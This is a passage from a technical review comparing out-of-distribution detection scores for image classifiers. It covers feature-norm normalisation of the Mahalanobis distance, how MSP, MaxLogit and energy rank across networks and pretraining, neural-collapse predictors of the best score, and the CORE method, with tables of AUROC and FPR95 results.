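| Network | Near-OOD FPR95, original → normalised | Far-OOD FPR95, original → normalised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% → 65.4% | 32.2% → 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% → 58.7% | 27.7% → 33.4% |
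| ResNet-152 | 71.3% → 55.5% | 26.5% → 26.9% |

In these networks, the feature norm interfered with the detection of near-OOD images but helped with far-OOD ones. Removing it therefore made far-OOD detection worse, even where the overall average improved.

Normalisation also eliminated the failures on synthetic images. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of these images and counted a failure whenever a detector accepted at least 10% of the images of that kind. The original distance failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-trained ViT, while the normalised distance failed on none.

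Two later comparisons, which tested fewer architectures, support the result. Yang and colleagues found that normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance on all five networks and raised its average AUROC from 74.5% to 83.6%. Their ResNet-50, which used different weights, benefited greatly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that normalisation helped in 93% of the comparisons with VGG-13 but only 61% of those with a ViT. These gains show that variation in the feature norm often harms the Mahalanobis distance, but a score built to use the norm could still work in the same network.

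### The order of MSP, MaxLogit and energy

Shijo and colleagues compared six ImageNet networks. The FPR95 figures given earlier, in which MSP, energy and MaxLogit each did best on a different network, come from that comparison. The OOD sets were iNaturalist, SUN, Places365, Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
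| ResNet-50d | 75.7% / 77.8% | 74.8% / 80.3% | 73.9% / 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6% / 75.0% | 83.2% / 66.4% | 83.6% / 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.9% / 56.8% | 79.1% / 55.9% | 76.0% / 63.7% |
| ViT | 85.9% / 45.2% | 83.2% / 39.9% | 81.4% / 40.9% |
| Swin | 83.7% / 54.2% | 83.6% / 47.9% | 82.2% / 48.7% |
| EVA-02 | 88.0% / 40.9% | 87.6% / 36.6% | 86.9% / 34.8% |

MSP has the best FPR95 on one network, energy on two and MaxLogit on three, but MSP has the best AUROC on every network except MobileNetV3. The two measures favour different scores on four of the six networks, so the claim that each architecture needs a different score depends largely on FPR95. MSP may rank most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly while giving a small group of familiar images very low values.

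The comparison also cannot show whether architecture caused the differences, because each network had only one set of weights and the networks differed in training and accuracy. The 44-model comparison allows a better test because it includes some architectures both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. The figures are FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets.

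| Architecture | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 61.4% | 70.2% | 90.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 41.7% | 37.3% | 40.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | No | 58.8% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Yes | 36.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| DeiT3-B (a ViT) | No | 59.7% | 64.4% | 82.3% |
| DeiT3-B (a ViT) | Yes | 55.9% | 52.0% | 54.7% |

In all three architectures, MSP was the best of the three scores without the larger pretraining set and the worst with it, so the training data can change the scores' ranking as much as a new architecture does. The norm does not fully explain the transformer results, because after a final LayerNorm all three scores depend only on the feature's direction. The logits of the other classes must also matter.

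Shijo and colleagues use those logits by adding or subtracting a selected 10% of them. This lowered average FPR95 from 54.5% for MaxLogit to 47.8% and raised AUROC from 81.9% to 86.9%, barely above ViM's 86.7%.

### Can the geometry of a network predict the best score?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to replace such trial and error with measurements of the trained network. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained in three ways and on fine-tuned ViTs, with five random seeds for each combination of architecture and training method. Their OOD sets were iSUN, two versions of LSUN, SVHN, Places365 and Textures, grouped by similarity to the familiar data. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the average share of inputs that a detector wrongly accepts as its threshold varies, so lower is better.

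As OOD images grew less similar to the training data, the best-performing scores for VGG-13 changed from energy and MaxLogit to scores based on angles, class boundaries or nearest neighbours. The researchers suggest that scores unaffected by the norm overtake norm-sensitive logit scores on the least similar images, but they describe this reading as exploratory. They did not test the norm on its own.

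In the fine-tuned ViTs, class means and class weights were poorly aligned, with a mismatch of 0.85 to 1.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13. The best detection scores for these models often measured how much of a feature vector lay outside the main directions of the training data, as ViM's residual does.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of neural collapse to predict which scores would work well on a new network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it recommended about 8 of the 22 scores for each network. The best score on the recommended list came 55% to 80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single score did. This comparison favours the list because only the list's best score is counted. Compared with random lists of the same size, the improvement was 36% for the two more similar groups of OOD images and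 65% for the least similar group.

The predictor did not transfer well beyond related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned ViTs, it did about as well as a random list. Collapse measurements may explain some differences between networks, but they do not yet offer a general way to decide whether to trust the norm.

### CORE: keeping the direction of the remainder

Yang and colleagues designed CORE to avoid relying on one kind of evidence. They split a feature vector into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector and a perpendicular remainder. They average the remainders of each class's training images to get a typical direction for that class. For a new image, they compute the cosine between its remainder and the typical direction of its predicted class. The remainder's length doesn't affect this cosine.

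They then standardise the cosine and the energy score, using each one's mean and standard deviation on familiar data, and add the results. An image can therefore score low because its logits are weak or because its remainder points in an unusual direction. The table gives average AUROCs over eight OOD sets for each network.

| Network and familiar data | Energy | Direction of the remainder | CORE |
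|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

Combining the remainder with energy worked better than using either alone on every network. The remainder was more informative than energy on all three ImageNet networks, including the two transformers, so a direction that has little influence on the predicted class's logit can still identify unfamiliar images.

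Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to the perpendicular parts failing nearly independently. But perpendicular vectors need not produce statistically independent scores, and energy does not measure only the parallel part. In the two settings where they plotted the scores, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.40, which is low enough for the scores to complement each other but too high for them to be independent.

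CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 methods compared. However, a combination of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours scored well above CORE on the two CIFAR-100 networks, at 87.7% and 85.1%, and had a slightly lower average FPR95.

The amount of reference data also affects the ranking. For ImageNet, the main comparison gave each method only about 13 training images per class. KNN scored 44.8% on the ViT in that setting and 77.8% with the full training set, so much of its low score came from the small sample rather than the architecture. CORE rose only from 84.3% to 85.1%. With the full set, the normalised Mahalanobis distance nearly matched CORE at 84.8%.
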